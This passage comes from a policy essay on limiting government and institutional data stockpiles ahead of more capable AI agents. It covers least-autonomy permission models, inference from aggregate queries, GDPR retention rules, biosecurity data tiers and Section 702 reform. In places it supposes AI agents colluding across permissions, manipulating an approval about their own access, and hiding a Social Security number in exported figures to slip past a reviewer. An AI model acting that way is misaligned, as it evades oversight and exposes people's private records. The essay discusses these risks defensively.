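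An office can instead attach a single budget to the data and count every agent's questions against it, but honest agents use it up too. If 1,000 agents share a total ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.001, and in the salary example the average for a million people is typically off by 200 instead of 2. The office can't refill the budget by cutting off old users either, because, as Wei and Xiong point out, revoking access doesn't recall information already released.

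Agents can also combine their permissions. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege doesn't account for this because it treats each agent's access separately. Parisel's alternative, "least autonomy", accounts for what an agent could do together with every agent it can influence.

The model arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with branches for departments such as finance and engineering. Two resources are far apart if the smallest branch containing both is near the top of the tree, and sensitivity can double the distance. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The model links such a pair if their permissions cover resources at least a chosen distance apart. It then expands each agent's permissions to include those of every agent it can reach through these links.

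A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's combined permissions stretch further than a set limit.
- Somebody has explicitly authorised every link.
- No linked agents could help each other past an approval, or connect areas that policy says to keep separate.

In Parisel's invented company, one agent writes evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release something to the first. Each agent's permissions are acceptably narrow, but the model flags the pair because the first agent could manipulate the decision about its own access.

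Parisel proves two properties of the model. The distance between two resources is never more than the larger of their distances to any third resource, which makes the measure consistent. Lowering the threshold for a link, or looking at a larger group of agents, never removes a collusion warning. The three conditions, the sensitivity weights and the design procedure are only proposals. The organisation has to choose the thresholds itself, and Parisel hasn't tested the model on real agents. A warning means that agents could combine their permissions, but it isn't evidence that they have.

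The model would also miss the salary trick, because it tracks which resources agents can reach, and the trick works by subtracting one answer from another. If two agents can query one payroll table and nothing else, the distance between their permissions is zero. With any threshold above zero, the model then records no link between them, however many messages they exchange.

### Which limits hold against a better reasoner?

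If an agent can find combinations of questions that nobody in the office would think of, safeguards that rely on someone recognising a dangerous question or result will work less well. Limits on how much information the agent receives or takes away should still work.

A cap on the number of queries is fairly weak protection. Suppose each of 1,024 people may have an illness, and the system gives exact counts for any group. Asking about people one at a time takes 1,024 queries, but mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to identify everyone with the illness from 255 well-chosen counts. A differential privacy budget is stronger because its guarantee holds whatever the agent already knows and however well it reasons. But it limits only what the agent can learn from the inclusion of your own record, so a smarter agent may still guess your illness from patterns in other people's records.

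An office can also answer questions about its records without showing them, as the citizenship-checking system SAVE does with its true-or-false matches. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, however capable the agent is. But if the agent can choose its questions, it can halve the range of possible incomes each time and find any whole-number income below 131,072 in 17 questions. The office should therefore fix the question in advance, such as whether the claimant's income is low enough to qualify, and answer it once per claim.

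Research often needs full records. A secure research environment lets a user study them inside a closed system and controls what leaves, as the European health data rules require. The US has Federal Statistical Research Data Centers for this purpose. (Outside researchers who publish from them may still use noise, the U.S. Census Bureau says, with a disclaimer that their views are their own.)

A human reviewer might catch an exported table that describes only two patients, but would probably miss a Social Security number that an agent hid in nine unnecessary decimal places of an average. Rounding every figure and fixing the format of the results in advance leave less room to hide data, even if the reviewer can't follow the analysis. The AI model also has to run inside the environment, because sending records to an outside company's servers for processing takes them out of it.

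Labels that follow data are better at stopping copying than at stopping inference. If a summary of a confidential document keeps the document's label, an agent can't use the summary to get around the restriction. Usually a result takes the strictest label of anything that went into it. But if the average salary of ten people and the average of nine of them are both fit to release, this rule also allows the release of the tenth person's salary, which an agent can calculate from the two averages. Preventing that would take a special rule for that combination, and a more capable agent would find combinations that no rule covers. It is safer to treat everything an agent writes after reading confidential data as confidential until a person or a fixed program releases it, although this delays a lot of harmless work.

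Keeping collections apart is the safeguard that depends least on predicting what an agent can infer, because an agent can't deduce exact records it never receives. The agents also have to be kept apart. If one can read tax records, another can read medical records, and the two can exchange messages, they can combine the collections. Parisel's model is more useful here because it can flag linked agents that have access to areas the organisation wants to keep separate.

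Separation also prevents useful research, such as finding out whether a treatment helps patients return to work. If researchers can specify the question in advance, a fixed program can join the health and tax records and release only a noisy total, without giving any agent access to either collection.

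## Should stockpiles be limited before stronger agents arrive?

If an institution keeps two collections of records apart, whoever runs it can still join them later. It could instead hold fewer records, or hold them for less time. The drawbacks would be immediate, mostly research that can't be done and fraud that goes undetected, while part of the benefit would be protection against AI agents that don't exist yet.

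### From no new links to no collection

Suppose a benefits office holds 10 million records and wants to reduce the damage a future agent could do with them. The mildest step is to stop connecting them to anything else. Guariglia and Trujillo (2025) argue in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* that governments often had good reasons for keeping records separate, such as stopping one branch from using another's data to punish or harass people. A freeze on new links disrupts little, because nobody depends on those links yet. It is also the easiest limit to undo, since the next head of the office can lift it in a day.

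The office could also give some records to another custodian. Old case files might go to a research archive that answers to a different minister, while a third body keeps the list showing which file belongs to whom. Anyone who wanted to misuse the files would then have to persuade several institutions or break into several systems.

An expiry date makes deletion routine. An office that gathers a million records a year and keeps them for ten years holds about 10 million, and a three-year limit would leave about 3 million. But the risk to people falls by less than the number of records, because everyone who claimed in the last three years is still in the database. The limit removes only their older records, such as those of a long illness eight years ago.

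Existing records are hard to delete completely because copies survive in backups and contractors' systems, and a model trained on the records retains some of their information. Once the last copy is gone, though, a new government can't order the records restored, and medical researchers can't recover them either.

The strongest option is not to collect the data, which may mean redesigning the service. For example, an office that pays a benefit only to poor families needs to know each family's income. It would not need that information if it paid the benefit to every family with children, but it would then be paying rich families too.

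### How Europe limits what institutions keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, combines several of these limits. Three of the principles in Article 5 matter most for stockpiles:

- Purpose limitation: an institution must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not use the data in a way that is incompatible with them.
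- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require.
- Storage limitation: the institution may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

So the benefits office may ask for a claimant's income if the claim depends on it, but not for the claimant's religion. It may not sell the answer to a lender, and it must eventually delete the record or make it anonymous. The GDPR doesn't specify how many years records may be kept, so each institution chooses a period and must be able to defend it. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

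Article 5 makes a large exception for research, statistics and public archives. These uses count as compatible with the original purpose, and institutions that apply safeguards may keep records longer for them. Parliaments can also authorise new uses of public records by law, within limits, so Article 5 restrains a government with a majority less effectively than a careless company.

Companies don't always delete personal data when the law requires it. In 2018 the Hungarian telecoms company Digi copied customer data into a test database while fixing a fault, then left it there. The following year an ethical hacker accessed the details of about 322,000 people. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that making such a copy can be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but that keeping it after the tests breaks the rule on how long personal data can be stored.

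Berlin regulators found in 2017 that the landlord Deutsche Wohnen kept tenants' records in an archive with no way to delete them. They were still unsatisfied in 2019 and fined the company €14.5 million. The company was still fighting the fine in court four years later. In Denmark, prosecutors sought a 1.5 million kroner fine against a furniture chain for keeping data on at least 350,000 former customers. A district court set the fine at 100,000 kroner, or about four euro cents per customer, and the prosecutors appealed.

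These are cases that somebody caught, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. It is also hard to know how much more data European institutions would hold without Article 5. But evidently someone has to enforce the rule, and an office can break it just by forgetting about a database.

The EU is now considering looser rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal even if it could identify someone. Member states rejected that change in the position they agreed on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can begin once the European Parliament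 has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The member states accepted a new provision on AI. According to the campaign group noyb, the provision would automatically treat a company's use of personal data "in the context of AI" as a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for using data without asking permission. noyb's *AI* (2026) warns that large technology companies could then use all the data they have collected over decades with almost no restrictions.

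That may go too far. A legal ground is only one of the GDPR's requirements. Under Article 5, a company would still have to argue that training an AI system is compatible with the purpose for which it collected your messages. People could also still object in some cases. But Europe adopted this limit before the AI boom, and it is under pressure now that the data has become more valuable, which suggests that early limits may not last.

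### The argument for early limits

The case for limiting stockpiles now goes roughly like this:

1. Later AI systems will extract more from the same records.
2. Institutions can change their access rules, and attackers can break them.
3. Nobody can recall a copy once it has escaped.
4. Limits are cheaper before institutions depend on the data.
5. So institutions should limit their stockpiles before stronger agents arrive.

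There is good evidence that better systems get more out of the same records. For example, when Lermen and colleagues used a reasoning model, their system identified hundreds of times as many people as the classical method did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) similarly argues that location data and browsing histories are much more useful to an AI system than to a human analyst who has to review each record.

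But an agent can't work out somebody's diagnosis from a 2015 postcode, however capable it is, and old records describe people who have since moved, married or changed jobs. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns governments expecting large benefits from pooling data that collecting it is much cheaper and easier than turning it into an AI advantage, partly because data stops being representative as the world changes. These limits should also lower our estimate of the harm, though probably by less, since a thief can tolerate more errors than a hospital. The premise that stronger agents will extract more from stored data holds best for long free-text files and linked histories, and worst for old tables with few fields.

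The claim about access rules is hard to dispute after the past two years in the United States. Chatham House points out that a new regime can revoke privacy controls, and that a change in criminal law can make old data dangerous, such as records of past abortions in a state that later bans abortion. But a government can also repeal limits on data collection.

Such limits can also take effect slowly. Congress let a power to collect business records expire in March 2020, but agencies may still use it for investigations that began earlier, according to *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Lee, 2026). Deletion still has an advantage over an access rule. A government that repeals an access rule can search the records immediately, whereas one that repeals a deletion rule has to gather the data again. People would notice the new collection, and some would give false information.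 Early deletion rules therefore provide time and warning, which could be valuable, but they don't make misuse impossible.

The premise that copied data is rarely recovered also holds. Microsoft withdrew a public dataset with millions of images of more than 100,000 people after it emerged that companies building surveillance technology had used it. Chatham House calls collections like this "runaway datasets". Some copied data, such as an address, may be useless in five years, but a fingerprint lasts a lifetime. The premise supports limits on data that hasn't leaked, but it counts against limits on data that has, because the personnel office can't recover its files from the intruders by deleting its own copies.

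The last premise, about cost, is plausible but has the least evidence. Deutsche Wohnen's archive shows how awkward it can be to add deletion to a system built without it. The Foundation for American Innovation expects that if surveillance grows along with AI, it will be very hard to reverse. But institutions know least about the value of data when they have just started collecting it, so an early limit is more likely to destroy something useful. In many cases it is also already too late for an early limit. The Social Security Administration, for example, can't delete the earnings histories it uses to calculate pensions.

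Together, the premises make a good case for restricting new links, new purchases, and sensitive details that nobody uses, but a much weaker case for deleting the core records of a tax or pensions office.

### What limits would cost

The best argument against early limits is that deleting data destroys answers to questions nobody has asked yet. In 2019, Danish researchers reported on 657,461 children whose vaccinations, diagnoses and family ties they had linked through national registers. They found that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella did not raise the risk of autism, even in children with an autistic brother or sister. They followed some of the children for more than a decade, so a three-year expiry date would have made the study impossible. Nobody could have listed every future question when the registers began. When deletion prevents a study, the loss goes unnoticed because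 there is nothing to report.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Linking databases can catch some of it. When Social Security gave the Treasury temporary access to its full list of deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered more than $31 million in wrong payments in five months, and it projected a net benefit of $215 million over three years. That is an excellent return on one link, but the projected benefit averages about 0.03 percent of the lower fraud estimate per year, so it gives little idea of what a fully unified database would recover.

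Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, wants the U.S. to put all its national data in one database. He spoke by video to a summit in Dubai in February 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to 'unify all the national data'*). Ellison argues that current AI models can't easily use a country's data because it is scattered, and that a single platform is "the missing link" (World Governments Summit, *Oracle CTO*). A government could then "ask whatever question you like", according to TechRadar. Its article *Oracle head Larry Ellison wants to put all America's data into one* lists personalised medical treatment, better harvests and less fraud among the benefits he expects.

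Oracle sells databases, so Ellison has an interest in this, but the complaint about scattered data is sound. Agents in the experiments often failed because they couldn't find the right file. However, the proposal goes much further than the benefits require. A model that advises farmers on their soil doesn't need their medical records in the same database, and a system in which officials can ask whatever they like has no purpose limitation.

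Forethought has warned about AI-enabled coups, but it has also warned that the US government is adopting AI too slowly. If companies keep pulling ahead, the government may be unable to test advanced models, supervise AI agents or respond to fast-moving threats, and elected institutions may lose influence to whoever has capable AI. Disorganised and undigitised data is one reason for the delay. Forethought also expects that a government that falls behind will eventually rush to adopt AI, probably during a crisis, when it has the least time for testing and security.

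Early limits have a serious problem. An office that refuses to organize its records today might only delay pooling until a frightened government does it all in one month, with nobody on staff who understands the controls.

The uses that Forethought describes include enforcing export controls, finding weaknesses in important software and spotting market manipulation. Few require a merged file on every citizen. Forethought recommends both better data infrastructure and controls on AI systems' access to data. An agency can label and clean its records without linking them to another agency's or keeping them forever.

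Some research can also be done quite well under strict limits. In 2020 the OpenSAFELY project analysed the health records of more than 17 million adults in England to find out who was most likely to die of COVID-19, without researchers taking copies of the records away. Separate custody preserved most of the research benefit in that case, but an expiry date on the data might have removed the medical histories the study relied on.

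### Would somebody else hold the data anyway?

Deleting an institution's records may change very little if brokers, rivals or foreign states have the same information. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data for law enforcement. A police force that had to delete its location records could soon buy similar ones.

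The strength of this objection depends on the type of record. Brokers sell plenty of location histories, but they don't have everybody's tax returns or confidential case notes. It also depends on who might misuse the data. A foreign state with a stolen copy can blackmail people, but it can't stop their pensions or send the local police. Legislatures can also regulate brokers, so a law that limits government collections could limit purchases too. If purchases aren't limited, agencies will probably buy much of the data they are no longer allowed to keep.

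The argument about rival states is weaker than it sounds. China's records on its own citizens may help Chinese companies train better models, which could matter for competition with the United States, but they don't help anyone find a particular American. Chatham House worries that comparisons with authoritarian states will become an excuse for weak privacy laws, and cites a think tank that urged Congress in 2021 not to let privacy legislation limit the use of data for AI.

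### A simple cost test

Suppose a stockpile brings a yearly benefit B and an expected yearly harm H. A limit keeps a share r of the benefit and removes a share s of the harm. It pays when the harm it removes is larger than the benefit it gives up:

sH > (1 − r)B

With B = 100, r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the limit gives up 20 and removes half of H, so it is worthwhile only if H exceeds 40. The table lists this threshold for other values of r and s, with B still at 100.

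| Benefit kept | Half the harm removed | A quarter removed | A tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 500 |

Mild limits can be worthwhile even if the danger is modest, as long as they remove some of it. The harm needed to justify a limit is three quarters lower in the top row than in the middle one, so a secure research environment can be a better choice than deletion even when it protects somewhat less.

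Substitution lowers s, the share of harm that a limit removes. If a limit would have removed half the harm, but 60 percent of that half returns through brokers and stolen copies, s falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The harm without a limit, H, must then exceed 100 instead of 40 to justify the limit. If the entire half returns, s is zero and no level of harm can justify the limit.

However, substitution can also raise r, because honest users have access to the same brokers as dishonest ones. Suppose a benefits office deletes its income records but can check incomes through a credit agency, so it keeps 90 percent of the records' benefit instead of 80 percent. Even if s has dropped to 0.25, H still only needs to exceed 40. People who raise the substitution objection usually count the harm from replacement data but not the benefit.

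H is the hardest number to estimate. Past data breaches give prices for part of it. After thieves took data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, the company agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, or roughly $4 a person. There is no similar record of prices for catastrophes. In the first example, if B is $100 million a year, H must exceed $40 million a year for the limit to be worthwhile. For a disaster that would cost $400 billion, this means the stockpile must add more than one chance in 10,000 of the disaster each year. H would be $400 million if the added chance were one in 1,000 and $4 million if it were one in 100,000, and nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures.

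Even in hindsight, historians can't agree on how much the Dutch population registers added to the death toll. Putting a dollar value on persecution is dubious in itself. The test also adds up gains and losses across people, so a small minority could bear nearly all of H while everyone else shares B.

B is also uncertain. Chatham House recommends allowing for the possibility that a planned AI system won't work. If the benefit is only planned and has an even chance of never arriving, its expected value is 50, and the required H in the first example drops from 40 to 20.

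The answer also depends on timing. Suppose H is only 10 for the next three years and then jumps to 100 when stronger agents appear. With r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, a limit adopted today loses 15 a year for three years, then gains 30 a year. If the limit would work just as well in three years, it would be better to wait and avoid losing the 45. But if copies have spread by then and s has fallen to 0.2, the late limit removes harm worth 20 and causes an equal loss, so it gains nothing. The prospect of stronger AI is therefore not enough to justify a limit now. The case for acting early depends on whether waiting makes limits less effective or more expensive, which will vary by collection.

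### Limiting biological data by hazard

Biologists are already debating limits on data based on what an AI system could learn from it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of certain viruses, and the highest level covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Controls get stricter at each level and apply only to newly created data.

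Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. But Evo 2 regained some of the missing ability when some of the paper's authors later trained it further on viruses that infect humans, so data that is still available can undo the precaution. Jassi Pannu, one of the authors, makes the same point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She wants legitimate researchers to have access, but not through anonymous, untraceable downloads.

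Researchers could use data at the top levels only inside a secure research environment. Other controls include download limits, logs of who read what, and decoy records that no legitimate project would need. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers for the AI tools rather than the data, with checks on who the users are.

Much of this would work for records about people, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY and other health databases as their models. A benefits office could plant a few fictitious claimants and raise the alarm if an agent opened their files. It could also leave most data alone and reserve the strictest rules for a small top tier, which might contain fingerprints, religion and linked life histories. It could test its choices as the biologists did, by measuring what an agent can do with and without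 a collection.

Grading each collection separately would miss the risks of combining them, though. EBRC (2026), a US research consortium for engineering biology, warns that combining biological records that are individually low-risk can identify people or reveal properties of a pathogen that no single collection would. The problem is worse for records about people, because so many collections describe the same person. A collection's tier would have to depend on what other data its holder can link to it, and would need revising whenever that changed.

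Who holds the data also matters more for personal records than for virus sequences. A dangerous virus's sequence is hazardous in almost anyone's hands, so it makes sense to restrict it to a trusted institution. With a list of names and religions, the trusted institution may itself be the threat, because a list that is harmless under one government may be deadly under the next.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a significant outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that a committee would probably act too slowly. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine designers were using early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The committee would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the disease was.

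An emergency exception may be granted too late for pathogen data and too easily for records about people, as it was in 1942 when Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census. An emergency rule for personal records should probably be narrow, expire automatically and require a judge's approval.

### Bills before Congress

The US bills closest to these ideas concern data that agencies buy and communications that they intercept. They would not limit the tax and benefit records that agencies collect themselves.

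Most of the debate is about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who talk to those foreigners, and can then search the collection for an American's name. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which members of both parties introduced in March 2026, would renew the programme for four years with new limits.

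The bill would count a search "by automated means" as a query, according to Senator Lee's office, so an AI agent's searches would fall under the same rules as a person's. Agencies would have to log and justify each query and name the employee who started it. They would need a warrant or court order to read an American's messages, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and cyber defence. But they could still run the search and see metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, without a warrant. An agent could run thousands of these searches a day, far more than a person could, and use the metadata to map people's contacts, provided that each search had a foreign intelligence purpose.

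The bill would also require agencies to destroy, within five years of collection, most information about Americans that they hadn't found to contain foreign intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation says agencies already keep such material for up to five years, so this may partly put existing practice into law.

The bill would also restrict what agencies can buy from data brokers. Senator Lee's office describes a ban on purchases by federal law enforcement agencies, while Representative Lofgren's office says it covers the federal government. That difference would matter to the Pentagon, which wanted to use AI on commercial data. The bill exempts some public data, as well as Americans' data that an agency can't reasonably separate from a larger dataset. Companies could still voluntarily hand over data other than location data. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the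 bill but would like Congress to narrow that gap.

Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), a letter from a large coalition, asks Congress to require court approval before agencies buy sensitive data and feed it into AI systems. The House passed a bill with that aim in 2024, but it did not become law. Montana's legislature unanimously approved a similar limit for state agencies in 2025.

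Opponents in Congress say that warrants would slow down urgent national security investigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) answers that the bill has an emergency exception, and that investigators with good evidence against an American could get a warrant. It also cites a 2023 report by the government's privacy watchdog, which found that agencies had not shown that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. In the cost test, r would be high for this limit. However, two of the watchdog's five members disagreed with its call for court approval, and outsiders can't examine the classified cases that the dispute depends on.

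Another bill, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, would have the Justice Department audit the FBI's searches for Americans afterwards instead of checking them beforehand. The AI Guardrails Act from Senator Slotkin's office (2026) would leave the data where it is but ban the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed something similar. Slotkin took it as a good sign that the starting text of the Senate's annual defence bill included AI limits, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. A ban on the Defense Department alone would not restrict the FBI, Homeland Security or anyone else who controls an agent.

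Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). Collection still continues because the court approvals behind it last until March 2027. In November, Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) urged leaders not to slip a renewal into the defence bill before the start of the new Congress, in which supporters of privacy reform expect to have more leverage. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pushing for a renewal before then.
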